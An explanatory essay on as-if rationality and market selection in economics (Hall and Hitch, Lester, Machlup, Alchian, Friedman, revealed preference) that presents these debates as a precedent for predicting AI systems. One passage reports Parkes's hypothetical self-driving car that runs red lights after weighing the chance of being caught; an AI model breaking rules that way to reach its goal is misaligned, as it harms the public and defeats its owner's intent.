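# As-if rationality and market selection in economics as a precedent for predicting AI

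## Why economists assume that firms maximize profit

Profit maximization is the assumption that a firm does whatever leaves it the most money after costs. Economists build much of their theory of markets on it, and use it to work out how a tax affects a price or how a wage rise affects employment. Few of them think it describes every manager. In their economics dictionary entry *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) grant that some firms and investors surely behave otherwise, then ask whether that matters for predictions about the market. Many economists have answered that it mostly does not, but they give different reasons, which hold in different circumstances.

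### A market small enough to check by hand

Take a town with two bakeries and five people who each want one cake. The most they would pay is $10, $9, $8, $6 and $4. Bakery A can make its first cake for $2, a second for $5 and a third for $9, because the later ones need overtime and a worse oven. Bakery B can make one for $3 and another for $7. Suppose too that neither bakery can move the price by itself. (With two sellers that is a stretch. With hundreds it is reasonable.)

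At a price of $6.50, bakery A earns most by making two cakes. The first brings a profit of $4.50 and the second $1.50, while a third would lose $2.50. Bakery B earns most by making one. Economists call the cost of making one more unit marginal cost and the income from selling it marginal revenue. A profit-maximizing firm expands production as long as marginal revenue exceeds marginal cost. This reasoning is called marginal analysis, or marginalism.

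Supply is the number of cakes the bakeries would offer at each price, and demand is the number that people would buy. At $4.50, people would want four cakes but the bakeries would offer only two. At $8.50, the bakeries would offer four and sell two. At $6.50, or anywhere between $6 and $7, supply and demand are both three. This is the competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer.

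When someone who values a cake at $10 buys one that cost $2 to make, the buyer and seller together gain $8, whatever the price. This is called a gain from trade. In the three equilibrium trades, the buyers get cakes they value at $27 in total, which cost $10 to make, so the total gain is $17. No other set of trades in this town would produce a larger gain. Allocative efficiency is the realized gain as a share of the largest possible gain, so here it is 100 percent.

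Now suppose both bakers make a mistake, so that A bakes only one cake and B bakes two. The town still has three cakes, and buyers still want exactly three at $6.50, but the cakes cost $12 to make instead of $10. The gain falls to $15 and efficiency to 88 percent. An economist who had assumed profit maximization would have predicted the price and the total correctly, but not how many cakes each bakery made.

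### Managers who priced by rule of thumb

In 1939 two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, published what 38 firms had told them about setting prices. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin 1997) recounts the dispute that followed. A high proportion of the firms used what Hall and Hitch called full-cost pricing. They estimated the average cost of a unit at some "normal" level of output, added a percentage, and charged the total. This rule takes no account of marginal cost or demand, so it could maximize profit only by accident. Hall and Hitch thought managers had little choice, since producers cannot know how much they would sell at prices they have never charged.

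They then made their own case less clear by the way they explained why prices had held steady in the 1930s while output fell. They supposed that each firm expects its rivals to match a price cut but not a price rise, and so leaves its price alone. As Mongin points out, that explanation works only for firms that know something about their demand and maximize profit.

The American economist Richard Lester made a different argument against the assumption in 1946. In the bakery town, if higher wages added $4 to the cost of every cake, only two would be worth baking, at a price between $8 and $9, so output and employment would fall. But a minimum wage established around 1940 had raised labor costs in the South relative to the North, and employment in some of the affected industries had still grown more in the South. Lester also asked companies what they did when their relative costs rose. Most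 often they looked for efficiencies. Labor-saving equipment, harder selling and changes in price or quality were less common responses, and cutting output and employment was the least common. Lester inferred that a company that could find efficiencies after a wage rise had not been maximizing profit before it.

Fritz Machlup answered both attacks that same year. He distrusted questionnaires because he considered the samples unrepresentative and the answers ambiguous. He also argued that the findings counted against only the simplest textbook model, of short-run profit maximization under perfect competition, and that other marginalist models could explain them. For example, a fixed markup might be a cartel's way of holding its members to their agreement, or a businessman's rough guide to how customers would react to a higher price.

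Machlup was right that the surveys were weak evidence. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, noted that a substantial portion of the 38 firms did not follow the full-cost rule, or followed it only when demand was favorable. In a later survey, 36 of 50 firms reported pricing on cost, but detailed studies of single industries, such as newsprint and farm machinery, did not support the rule. General Motors calculated an elaborate cost-plus price for its cars but usually charged less to compete with other carmakers, so demand still affected its prices.

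None of this shows that firms maximized profit, though. The theory supplies a sharp formula for the markup of a firm with some power over its price:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

Here P is the price, MC is marginal cost, and e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales drop when the price rises 1 percent. If e is 4, the margin should be a quarter of the price. Heflebower had evidence that margins moved roughly with the business cycle, and could have tried at least a coarse test of the formula. Mongin complains that he instead said only that demand matters somehow, which the profession took as a win for marginalism. By about 1955 most economists in America and Britain considered the matter settled. In *Theories of the Firm*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Machlup (1967) however called the dispute a draw if its aim had been to settle the fate of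 marginalism for good, because the textbooks had kept it and researchers were still trying to replace it.

### Does "maximize profit" mean anything under uncertainty?

Lester and Machlup were arguing about whether managers maximize profit. In the early 1940s, the economist Gerhard Tintner had raised a more serious difficulty, which Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, judged the only seriously damaging criticism. Suppose a baker can open a second shop, which is equally likely to earn $300 or lose $100, or buy a new oven, which is equally likely to earn $50 or $90. The shop would earn $100 on average and the oven $70. But the baker cannot identify in advance which choice maximizes profit, because each has a spread of possible results, the spreads overlap, and nobody can know which result will occur. Which spread the baker prefers depends on the baker's taste for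 risk. According to the HET Website's *Choice under Risk and Uncertainty*, Tintner was among several writers who sensed that people choose among distributions of outcomes before anyone had a proper theory of how they do it.

Economists usually deal with this problem by redefining profit maximization as choosing the highest expected profit, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. On that definition the baker should open the shop. Alchian thought this begged the question because it ignores how widely the results are spread, and a baker who would be ruined by a $100 loss has good reason to care about the spread. He rejected profit maximization as advice for firms facing uncertainty, but thought it made perfect sense to say, after the fact, that a firm had earned the largest profit open to it.

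Decades later, Alchian dismissed both sides of the original dispute as irrelevant. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) reproduces his account, in which Lester said the theory was wrong because businessmen do not think in economists' terms, and Machlup said it was right because they do. This is slightly unfair to Machlup, who had already argued in his 1946 article that managers need not perform the calculations in the model. But Machlup apologized for a sentence in that article that gave the opposite impression.

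### One driver and the traffic

Machlup used the analogy of a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist would describe the driver as estimating the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, then calculating whether to pass. A real driver looks at the road and decides without doing this calculation. An as-if model treats people as if they optimized, without claiming that they calculate anything.

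Machlup argued that one can use the model to predict that fog will slow traffic and increase accidents, but not that Mr. X will slow down, let alone how fast he will drive. Similarly, price theory cannot predict what cotton textiles will cost or what the X Corporation will charge for them, and it offers only a guess, open to rebuttal, about how the X Corporation will respond to higher wages. It is designed only to predict how a wage increase will change textile prices in general, and even then it gives the direction of the change but no reliable number. These predictions also require many actors. If only a few cars are on the road, fog may not slow traffic at all, and one would then have to study the individual drivers.

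This restriction is sensible, and it explains how the forecast for the two bakeries could be right about the price and wrong about both firms. But it does not answer Lester's objection. As Mongin observes, part of the evidence from Lester and from Hall and Hitch concerned the kind of prediction that Machlup wanted to keep. How employment changes after a wage increase is a question about how firms as a group respond to a change in conditions. If the theory gets the direction of the employment change wrong, it can't be defended by saying that it was never about individual firms.

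### How a wrong model of the members can be right about the market

Blume and Easley name aggregation, learning and selection as possible reasons why a model that is wrong about individual participants in a market might still be right about the market as a whole.

The forecast for the bakery town held up because one baker made too few cakes and the other made too many, so their errors canceled in the total. Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel. If both bakers had read the same gloomy newspaper and made one cake each, the town would have had two cakes and a price above $8. The rules of a market can also help by preventing certain errors, so that even programs posting random prices may trade in an orderly way.

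Learning changes how each bakery behaves. Baker B notices that the second cake costs more to make than it sells for and drops it. Baker A tries making another cake and finds it profitable. If this continues long enough, the model becomes true of each bakery as well as of the town. Learning, where it works, therefore supports predictions about individual agents too. It works only if the bakers face much the same decision repeatedly and see results clear enough to correct their mistakes.

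Selection doesn't require anyone to learn anything. Firms that happen to do the profitable thing grow, the others shrink or close, and eventually the typical firm looks as though it had been maximizing profit. Alchian and Milton Friedman made this defense famous in the early 1950s. It relies on the profits firms actually earned, which is the only sense of maximum profit that Tintner's argument didn't rule out. But Blume and Easley note that if no firm in the market maximizes profit, competition can't select one that does. In the example of the blundering bakeries, at $6.50 bakery A still makes a profit of $4.50 and bakery B makes $3, so neither has to close until a better-run rival opens.

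Trading rules, learning and selection can each make a price forecast accurate in a stable market, so accuracy there doesn't show which mechanism is responsible. When conditions change, a forecast that depends on the trading rules can hold from the first day, while one that depends on learning fails until people have adjusted. If the forecast depends on selection, some firms may have to go out of business before it is accurate again, and the as-if model can be badly wrong in the meantime.

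### Machina economicus

For most of the twentieth century, the agents that economists modeled were people and firms run by people. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, wrote that AI researchers are trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called it *machina economicus* and expected such machines to satisfy idealized assumptions of rationality better than people do. Theories of market design, which had always fit people badly, might then be more relevant to an economy of AIs.

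If that had come fully true, the model would describe the agents directly, and nobody would need aggregation, learning or selection to justify it. But in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview about the paper, Parkes predicted that AIs would not be fully rational, because some problems are too hard for any machine to solve optimally. His example of perfect rationality achieved was a restricted two-player form of poker, which had taken decades of research. He thought *machina economicus* might need economic theories of its own.

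He also described a self-driving car told to reach the city as quickly as possible, which runs red lights after weighing the chance of getting caught. The car optimizes well, but its owner would be appalled. Assuming that a firm maximizes profit means assuming both that it wants profit and that it is good at getting it. An AI system could likewise be good at pursuing its goal, but that goal could differ from the one an outside observer's model assumes.

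AI systems present economists' old problem again, because they too fall short of ideal rationality, though in their own ways. Developers train them by rewarding some behavior over other behavior, which resembles learning. People let them trade with one another, which resembles aggregation, and companies compete to win users for them, which resembles selection. Which of these mechanisms carries over to AI systems, and under what conditions?

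## How market selection could replace rational choice

Market selection can in principle work even when managers know nothing and learn nothing. Alchian built much of his 1950 paper around this extreme case, though he did not think it described real businesses. He first wanted to see how much an economist could predict if nobody in the market had any foresight, and he then added foresight back in.

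### Profit without a plan

The baker choosing between a second shop and a new oven could not tell which would maximize profit, because the ranges of possible profit overlapped. If the shop were sure to earn at least $100 and the oven could never earn more than $90, the baker could simply choose the shop. Alchian defined uncertainty as this overlap, so in his terms a manager can follow the rule "maximize profit" only where there is no uncertainty.

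Alchian described the market's selection criterion as realized positive profit. A bakery closes because it loses money, whether its owner reasoned or guessed. How good a firm has to be depends on its actual competitors, so in a town of incompetent bakers the least incompetent will do well. Alchian also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to bold and lucky people instead of careful ones.

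A firm's profit depends on how it compares with its rivals, because they affect the price it can charge. A bakery that spends $80 on each batch of cakes makes money when a batch sells for $90. If lower-cost rivals expand and push the price down to $78, the bakery starts losing money even though it hasn't changed.

Alchian compared this to plants growing on the sunny side of a building. They grow there because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster, not because the plants want to be there. He wrote that it would be more accurate to say the environment had adopted the plants than to say they had adapted to it.

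### The road with the gasoline

In his best-known example, thousands of travelers set out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be the next day without knowing anything about the travelers. With 10,000 travelers and ten roads, about 9,000 will run out of gas. The other 1,000 will still be moving, and people will probably call them wise even though they chose their road by chance.

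If the gasoline is moved to another road, the travelers who stalled there can start again, while those on the old road soon stop. The economist can predict this new traffic pattern too, although no traveler has changed course.

Selection works only if somebody is on the right road. Alchian said that the travelers must be varied and willing to take risks. If all 10,000 had followed the car in front onto the same road without gasoline, none would have got through. The second half of the example is also easier than anything a real market faces, because the stalled travelers can wait by the roadside until gasoline reaches them, while a bankrupt bakery has sold its ovens and can't just start up again. When market conditions change, firms that suit the new conditions must already be among the survivors, or somebody has to start them.

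### Ten years of winning at coin tosses

Luck alone could explain why some firms have lasted a hundred years. Alchian illustrated this with a game he took from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. Half of the pairs finish after two tosses. Yet by Alchian's account, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years.

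His numbers are a little high. The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is approximately

√(2 / πn)

Ten years of play comes to about 105 million tosses, which leaves about 78 of the original million pairs. In each of them, one player has been ahead for ten years by luck alone. The number of surviving pairs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so playing a hundred times longer, for a thousand years, would still leave about 8.

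We therefore cannot infer good judgment from a firm's age without knowing how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. Alchian suggested that, if anything, there might be fewer old firms than luck alone would produce.

### A wage rise that no firm responds to

Alchian argued that when wages rise, an industry would shift toward using less labor even if every businessman in it truthfully said that he does not adjust his workforce in response.

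He gave no figures, so the ones here are made up. Suppose 50 bakeries work mostly by hand, using six hours of labor and $10 worth of equipment per batch. Another 50 use machines, with three hours of labor and $40 worth of equipment per batch. At a wage of $10 an hour, a batch costs $70 either way. When the wage rises to $12, a batch costs $82 by hand and $76 by machine. If the price settles at $78, the hand bakeries lose $4 on every batch and the machine bakeries make $2. If 20 of the hand bakeries then close and each remaining bakery still makes one batch a day, the average batch takes about 4.1 hours of labor instead of 4.5, even though no bakery has changed how it works.

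This prediction is about the representative firm, a set of averages for the whole industry that need not resemble any actual firm. In the example, no bakery uses 4.1 hours. Alchian borrowed the term from the economist Alfred Marshall. Economists had been trying to test the marginal theory of wages by asking managers what they do, and Alchian concluded that the theory could not be tested that way.

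That is a good answer to Lester's questionnaire, but not to his employment figures. Those figures covered whole industries, so they would have included the effect of any closures, and some still went against the theory. A defender could say that the closures had not happened yet, but without some idea of when they should happen, one could say that about any figures.

### Copying, and a nearsighted grasshopper

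Real managers do not choose at random, and Alchian did not claim that they do. He pointed out that people who study the same uncertain evidence reach different conclusions, so the range of things they try may look much as if they had tossed coins. He then added two kinds of purposeful behavior to the model.

One way firms could adapt was by imitation. A manager who cannot work out the best policy can see which firms are doing well and copy them. Copying also spares the manager a decision that would be hard to excuse if it turned out badly. Alchian thought many business customs had begun this way, including conventional markups like those Hall and Hitch had found. Imitation can also produce something new, since people copy imperfectly and some of the mistakes turn out to be profitable. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

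Imitation makes it harder to judge whether a common practice is a good one. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) use Alchian's paper against economists who stress human bias. They argue that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as excessive bureaucracy, may keep people's biases in check, and they treat the persistence of these defects as strong evidence that they do. If thousands of firms had each arrived at the same practice independently and prospered, luck would be a poor explanation. But if they copied it from a few successful firms, the practice may have had little to do with the success.

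The other addition was trial and error. A baker changes something, keeps the change if profit rises and reverses it if profit falls. This leads to the best possible result only if the baker can tell whether each trial succeeded and every step along the way is an improvement. Alchian illustrated the second requirement with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can reach the top of its rock by always crawling upward, but it might have to climb down first or hop to another rock to reach the top of the mound. Likewise, a baker who adds or drops one cake at a time may find the best output for the present oven. An oven three times the size might earn more, but only after a year of losses, so the baker will never get there by small steps that must each raise profit immediately.

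The other requirement fails when conditions keep changing. If a baker introduces a larger cake in the same week that a factory opens nearby, higher sales do not show that the larger cake was a good idea. Alchian wrote that in a changing environment, individuals learn from a trial only whether the result was tolerable, and trial and error becomes a matter of surviving or not. He considered the available evidence "overwhelmingly unfavorable" to the idea that businesses meet the two requirements.

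### What the economist can predict

On this account, an economist who knows what a firm needs to survive can predict which kinds of firm will become more common after conditions change. When wages rise, firms that use less labor will become more common. The economist can't predict that any particular firm will change, or even that any firm will, and can't assume that the industry will reach the optimum, which nobody in the market knows. Alchian warned that economists who expect businesses to converge on what perfect foresight would have recommended "may be pushing" their luck. He said that how far to trust a forecast about a tax or a minimum wage depends on how close firms were to the optimum before. Lester's companies had apparently not been very close, since they looked for efficiencies only after wages rose.

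This is the weak version of the selection argument, which covers only the direction in which a population of firms will shift. In the strong version, the surviving firms are close to the optimum, so an economist can treat each one as a profit maximizer. Levallois attributes something like the strong version to Alchian, reading him as saying that industries eventually consist of maximizing firms. This reading has some basis, because Alchian wrote that survival conditions may push firms toward the unknowable optimum. But he said only that they may, and his warning about luck comes later in the same paper.

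He had a good reason for caution. How common a behavior becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely they are to survive if they do. Suppose 1,000 bakeries open in a town. Ten of them keep careful accounts, which gives them an 80 percent chance of surviving each year. The other 990 don't, and their chance is 20 percent. At the end of the first year, 8 careful bakeries and 198 careless ones are left. If no more opened, the careful ones would be in the majority within four years. But if another 1,000 open every year in the same proportions, the year-end numbers settle at about 40 careful bakeries and 248 careless ones. Most of the bakeries are therefore still careless, even though selection strongly favors careful accounts.

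Alchian thought the two probabilities were probably related, since people try to do what works, but he saw no reason to assume the relation was close. An economist therefore has to know what firms are trying as well as what would succeed.

### Enke and Friedman raise the claim

Alchian wrote the paper to clarify the issues for himself and his graduate students. In his introduction to *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (Alchian 2006), the editor, Daniel Benjamin, recounts that Alchian submitted it to a journal only after considerable prodding from his colleague Stephen Enke and then encouragement from Milton Friedman. Enke and Friedman both later made stronger claims for selection than Alchian had.

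In his 1951 version of the argument, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote, Enke says that in the long run active competition will leave only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized, through skill or luck. The economist can then predict totals as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit.

The argument also assumes that competition is intense enough to leave firms almost no room for error. Suppose the lowest possible cost of a batch of cakes is $70, including just enough profit to keep the owner in business. If a batch sells for $90, a bakery can waste up to $20 on each one and survive. If efficient bakeries keep opening and push the price down to $72, it can waste only $2. In general, a surviving firm can waste no more than the difference between the price and the lowest possible cost. As competition shrinks that difference to nearly zero, only firms with close to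 the lowest possible cost can survive.

However, the price will not fall that far by itself. If the best existing bakery has a cost of $78, the price will stop falling at about $78, and the most efficient bakery will still waste $8 on every batch. Enke's argument also requires that good firms can expand or multiply, and that conditions stay the same until the other firms have gone. Alchian had already considered the idea that making a profit and maximizing it are the same under perfect competition. He rejected it because it hid an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption."

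Friedman's version appeared in 1953, as part of a wider defense of as-if assumptions. He argued that a manager may act out of habit or by pure chance. If the manager's behavior matches what a well-informed maximizer of expected returns would do, the business will prosper and have the means to expand. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources, and only outside money can keep it going. He concluded, in a sentence that Blume and Easley quote, that one can accept the hypothesis of profit maximization largely because it sums up "the conditions for survival."

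Friedman gave growth a larger role, so that successful firms can gain ground before unsuccessful ones fail. But this requires firms to expand when they profit and to keep doing what earned the profit. If a bakery's owner picks a new method at random every January, last year's profit pays for a bigger bakery that does something else. Genes preserve successful traits in plants and animals, but Levallois notes that Alchian never made clear what would preserve successful methods in firms. Friedman's argument also requires that nobody rescue the losers and that there be something like Enke's competition, because firms can fail to maximize profit without losing resources, as the two blundering bakers in the bakery town did.

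*Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023), a student conference paper, shows how far survival alone can fall short of the strong version. In its model, each of two firms randomly chooses one of two inputs or an equal mix of both, and one of two products or an equal mix of both. The firms earn the maximum only if together they use both inputs equally and make both products equally. A new firm with new random choices replaces any firm that loses money, while a firm that at least breaks even repeats its choices. If this continues indefinitely, both firms end up earning the maximum in only about one case in six. In the other cases, they settle into an arrangement that is only good enough for survival.

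The model does not refute the weak version, because it never changes the conditions to see which way the firms shift. It is also not a fair test of Enke's argument, because it includes no third firm that could enter, do better and drive the others out. But it does show how heavily his argument depends on such a firm. Blume and Easley, among others, later tested the strong version in models where prices respond to what firms do, and found that it holds in some and fails in others.

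### Is the argument really about biology?

Edith Penrose, an economist later known for her theory of how firms grow, published the first criticism in 1952. Levallois describes her article and its background in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* Penrose accepted that an analogy can brighten up a dull explanation, but she thought it could explain something only if the things compared had enough in common, and that firms and organisms did not. People run firms on purpose, usually to make money, so a theory that ignores their motives omits the main cause of what it is supposed to explain. She also objected that biological language gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around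 it.

Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. He said he had added the comparison because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help. Levallois suspects that this reply was partly an easy way to avoid the issue, and quotes Alchian telling a conference decades later that he had simply applied "the well-known evolutionary theory." But the paper supports the 1953 reply, since its wage example works just as well without the plants.

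Levallois's own research also supports the reply. He argues that Alchian's reasoning was mainly statistical, and traces it to his training and early career. Alchian had learned statistics from the work of Ronald Fisher, who had recast natural selection as a theory about the averages and variation of whole populations. At RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, he then studied forecasts of how much labor it took to build airplanes. For a run of 1,000 planes, Levallois reports, the forecasts were off by 25 percent on average. Managers who faced errors of that size could hardly find an exact optimum. Physicists, however, could predict a whole without predicting its parts, such as the pressure of a gas without the path of each molecule, and Alchian mentioned this parallel in a footnote.

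A short formula gives the statistical core of the wage example. Let x be some characteristic of a firm, such as the hours of labor it uses per batch, and let s be its chance of surviving. If the surviving firms do not change and no new ones open, then

expected change in average x ≈ Cov(s, x) / average s

Cov(s, x), the covariance of s and x, is positive if firms with a higher x survive more often, and negative if they survive less often. In the example, the hand bakeries had an x of 6 and a survival rate of 60 percent, and the machine bakeries had an x of 3 and all survived. The covariance is −0.3 and the average survival rate is 0.8, so average labor per batch falls by 0.375 hours, from 4.5 to about 4.1. The formula doesn't include the optimum. If all the firms are alike, the covariance is zero and the average can't change, however badly the firms are run.

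Penrose also argued that if economists could tell which firms would survive, they would know how to make profits. Alchian answered that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. His answer seems right for the weak version. An economist can know that higher wages will favor bakeries that use less labor without knowing how to run a bakery.

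Her 1953 rejoinder, which Garcia Gojon summarizes, is harder to answer. Selection gives the same results as profit maximization only if competition is intense, and she argued that a model of random behavior gives no reason to expect intense competition. In Enke's version, the price falls because people notice that bakeries are making money and open more of them. People who act at random might open a bakery, but they are no more likely to do it when bakeries are profitable. The strong version doesn't require managers who calculate the optimum, but it still requires many people who seek profit and are free to pursue it.

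## What an as-if model claims and how far it predicts

Friedman's passage on selection comes from *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman 1966), an essay first published in 1953. In it he argued the much broader claim that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true, and should not hold false assumptions against it. If he was right, Lester and Machlup had little reason to argue about how managers think.

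### Leaves, billiards and falling balls

By a prediction Friedman meant a claim about any facts the theorist doesn't yet know, including past ones. A theory might imply that something happened in 1906, and a search of the records could then confirm or contradict it. He conceded that this test can't single out one theory, because infinitely many are consistent with any finite set of facts. Among those that pass, he preferred theories that need little information and predict precisely over a wide area. This helps to explain his most notorious remark, that important theories have wildly inaccurate assumptions. A theory that explains a lot with a little has to leave almost everything out. (He added in a footnote that false assumptions do not by themselves make a theory important.)

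One of Friedman's examples was the law of falling bodies, s = ½gt², which gives the distance s that an object falls in a vacuum in t seconds. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather doesn't. The air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases, so one can't tell from the pressure alone whether the formula will work for an object and has to test it by dropping the object.

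He then suggested that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the physics of light, and could move instantly to any free spot. The hypothesis implies that leaves are denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, but less so on the northern slope of a hill, and he thought these predictions fit experience. Leaves don't know physics and can't move around the tree, but the hypothesis is only about where they are. Friedman preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow because it belongs to a more general theory, not because its assumptions are more realistic.

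Similarly, we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming he knows the mathematics of the game and calculates every angle. The player might say he just figures it out. We trust the model anyway, because a player who couldn't get roughly the same results wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought businessmen's claims that they price at average cost were about as informative as the player's explanation. He compared surveys like those of Hall and Hitch to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

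Friedman's main evidence for profit maximization was that economists had applied it countless times without seeing it contradicted. He admitted that this evidence was hard to document and didn't document it. Lester's employment figures were the kind of test he was asking for. Friedman didn't discuss them, though he noted in a footnote that only one of the other writers in the dispute had mentioned them.

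### Can any behavior pass as maximizing?

Friedman's examples come with an objective, such as sunlight or profit. Even if economists may choose the objective after seeing the behavior, some behavior doesn't fit any objective. They can detect such behavior with revealed preference theory, which infers what people want from what they choose.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on rice and beans. In the first week rice costs $1 a pound and beans cost $2, and he buys 2 pounds of rice and 4 of beans. In the second week the prices are swapped, and he buys 4 pounds of rice and 2 of beans. Each week he turned down the other week's purchase, though it would have cost only $8 and left him $2 for more food. If he always prefers more food to less, he can't have been maximizing the same thing both times.

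Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the general rule. Write pₜ for the prices at time t, xₜ for the bundle of goods bought, and pₜ·x for what a bundle x would have cost. The purchase xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

which means that the buyer could have afforded xₛ when he chose xₜ. It is revealed preferred, without the "directly," if a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ,

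pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

In other words, the preferred bundle must not have been cheaper when the buyer chose the other one.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, connects this axiom to maximization. Choices satisfy the axiom if and only if there is a utility function, a formula that scores every bundle, for which each purchase has the highest score the buyer could afford. If any such function exists in which the buyer always wants a little more of something, there is also a well-behaved one, in which more is better and extra units add less and less. The theorem also offers a way to check. It must be possible to find a score uₜ and a positive number λₜ for every purchase so that, for every pair of purchases,

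uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

For the shopper, this means u₂ − u₁ is at most −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ is at most −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Real buyers make small mistakes, so economists also want to know how inconsistent a buyer's choices are. For Afriat's efficiency index, a bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e at which the choices no longer contradict each other. The shopper's alternatives cost 80 percent of what he spent, so his index is 0.8. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a low index as waste. If the shopper likes the two bundles equally, he could have been just as satisfied spending $8 each week, so he wasted 20 percent of his money.

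### The same purchases, two different forecasts

A shopper who always spends half of her $10 on each food passes the test. She buys 5 pounds of rice and 2.5 pounds of beans at the first week's prices, and 2.5 pounds of rice and 5 pounds of beans at the second week's prices. In each week the other bundle would have cost $12.50, which is more than her $10.

One utility function that fits her purchases is pounds of rice multiplied by pounds of beans. Splitting the money evenly always gives the largest product she can afford. She therefore behaves exactly as if she were maximizing that product, though she may never calculate it. An observer could not tell from her purchases whether she does.

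We can't identify her objective from her purchases either. Suppose we score each bundle by whichever is smaller, rice plus twice the beans or beans plus twice the rice. Both of her purchases score 10, the most that $10 could buy, although some other purchases would tie. Now let rice cost $1 and beans $4. If she maximizes the product, she will buy 5 pounds of rice and 1.25 of beans. If she maximizes the second score, she will buy 10 pounds of rice and no beans. The two models fit her past purchases equally well, but their predictions differ once prices change enough.

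More purchases at more varied prices would rule out some of the candidates, but no finite record would leave only one. Andrews, who proposes using such tests on language models, warns that a perfectly consistent system might still have a terrible objective.

### What is a false assumption for?

In *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, Musgrave (1981) distinguished three kinds of unrealistic assumption that Friedman had treated as alike. An economist who assumes that bakers maximize profit could be making any of the three. If she means that bakers' mistakes have too little effect on the price to matter, she is making a negligibility assumption. If she means that her theory applies only to towns where bakers do maximize profit, she is making a domain assumption. If she is simplifying her reasoning and might drop the assumption later, it is a heuristic assumption.

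Musgrave argued that Friedman's praise of unrealistic assumptions was wrong about all three kinds. The philosopher Uskali Mäki helps to explain why in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*. A physicist who uses the formula for falling in a vacuum to predict the fall of a ball dropped from a roof relies on the claim that air makes no noticeable difference to this ball. That claim must be true, even though the ball does not fall in a vacuum. A claim about where a theory applies must also be true.

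Musgrave also suspected that economists switch from one kind of assumption to another when criticized. If told that bakers make mistakes, an economist might answer that the mistakes don't affect the price. If shown a town where they do, he might say that the theory was meant for more competitive towns. If the theory then fails in a competitive town, he might say that it was only a first approximation. Each answer may be reasonable, but each leaves the theory predicting less. Machlup made a domain assumption when he restricted price theory to markets with many firms, and as a result he could make no firm prediction about the X Corporation.

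A simplifying assumption can also distort the results. *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks 2005) describes an example from 1957, when Robert Solow measured productivity growth as the growth in output that increases in labor and capital could not explain. The calculation required marginal cost, which nobody could observe, so Solow assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost. Measured this way, American productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions. Robert Hall later argued that at least part of this pattern came from the assumption, because many firms charge more than marginal cost.

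In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki offers a more charitable reading of Friedman, in which a good theory isolates a real and important cause. He points out that "as if" can mean two things. It can mean treating a real cause as the only one, as when we say a ball falls as if gravity were the only force acting on it. It can also mean making up the cause, as when we say leaves are positioned as if they were seeking sunlight.

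Mäki also thinks Friedman drew the wrong parallel between physics and economics. The vacuum assumption removes a disturbance, whereas profit maximization is supposed to be the main cause, like gravity. The economic counterpart of the vacuum is the assumption that managers want nothing except profit. So economists may be able to cite the success of Galileo's formula to justify ignoring a manager's concern for fairness or reputation, but not to justify being wrong about whether managers seek profit at all.

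This makes Friedman's position easier to defend, but Mäki acknowledges that he has to set aside the example of the leaves. That example is the closest to the selection argument, in which firms end up with profitable methods whatever their managers want. An economist who relies on that argument is using "as if" in the fictional sense and needs some other real cause to explain why the fiction predicts anything.

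### Looking under the hood

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that economists should examine the assumptions of their theories even if only their predictions matter. He compared a theory to a used car. The buyer wants a car that drives well, but a test drive covers only a few miles, and a mechanic who looks under the hood can tell the buyer something about how the car will drive after that.

A defender of Friedman could answer that profit maximization has been tested for a very long time. Hausman, who compared examining a model's assumptions to inspecting a car, agreed that a good record makes the inspection less important, and that some faults don't matter, like a broken air conditioner in Alaska. But he thought the inspection was particularly important when someone wants to use the car in new circumstances, or when it has broken down.

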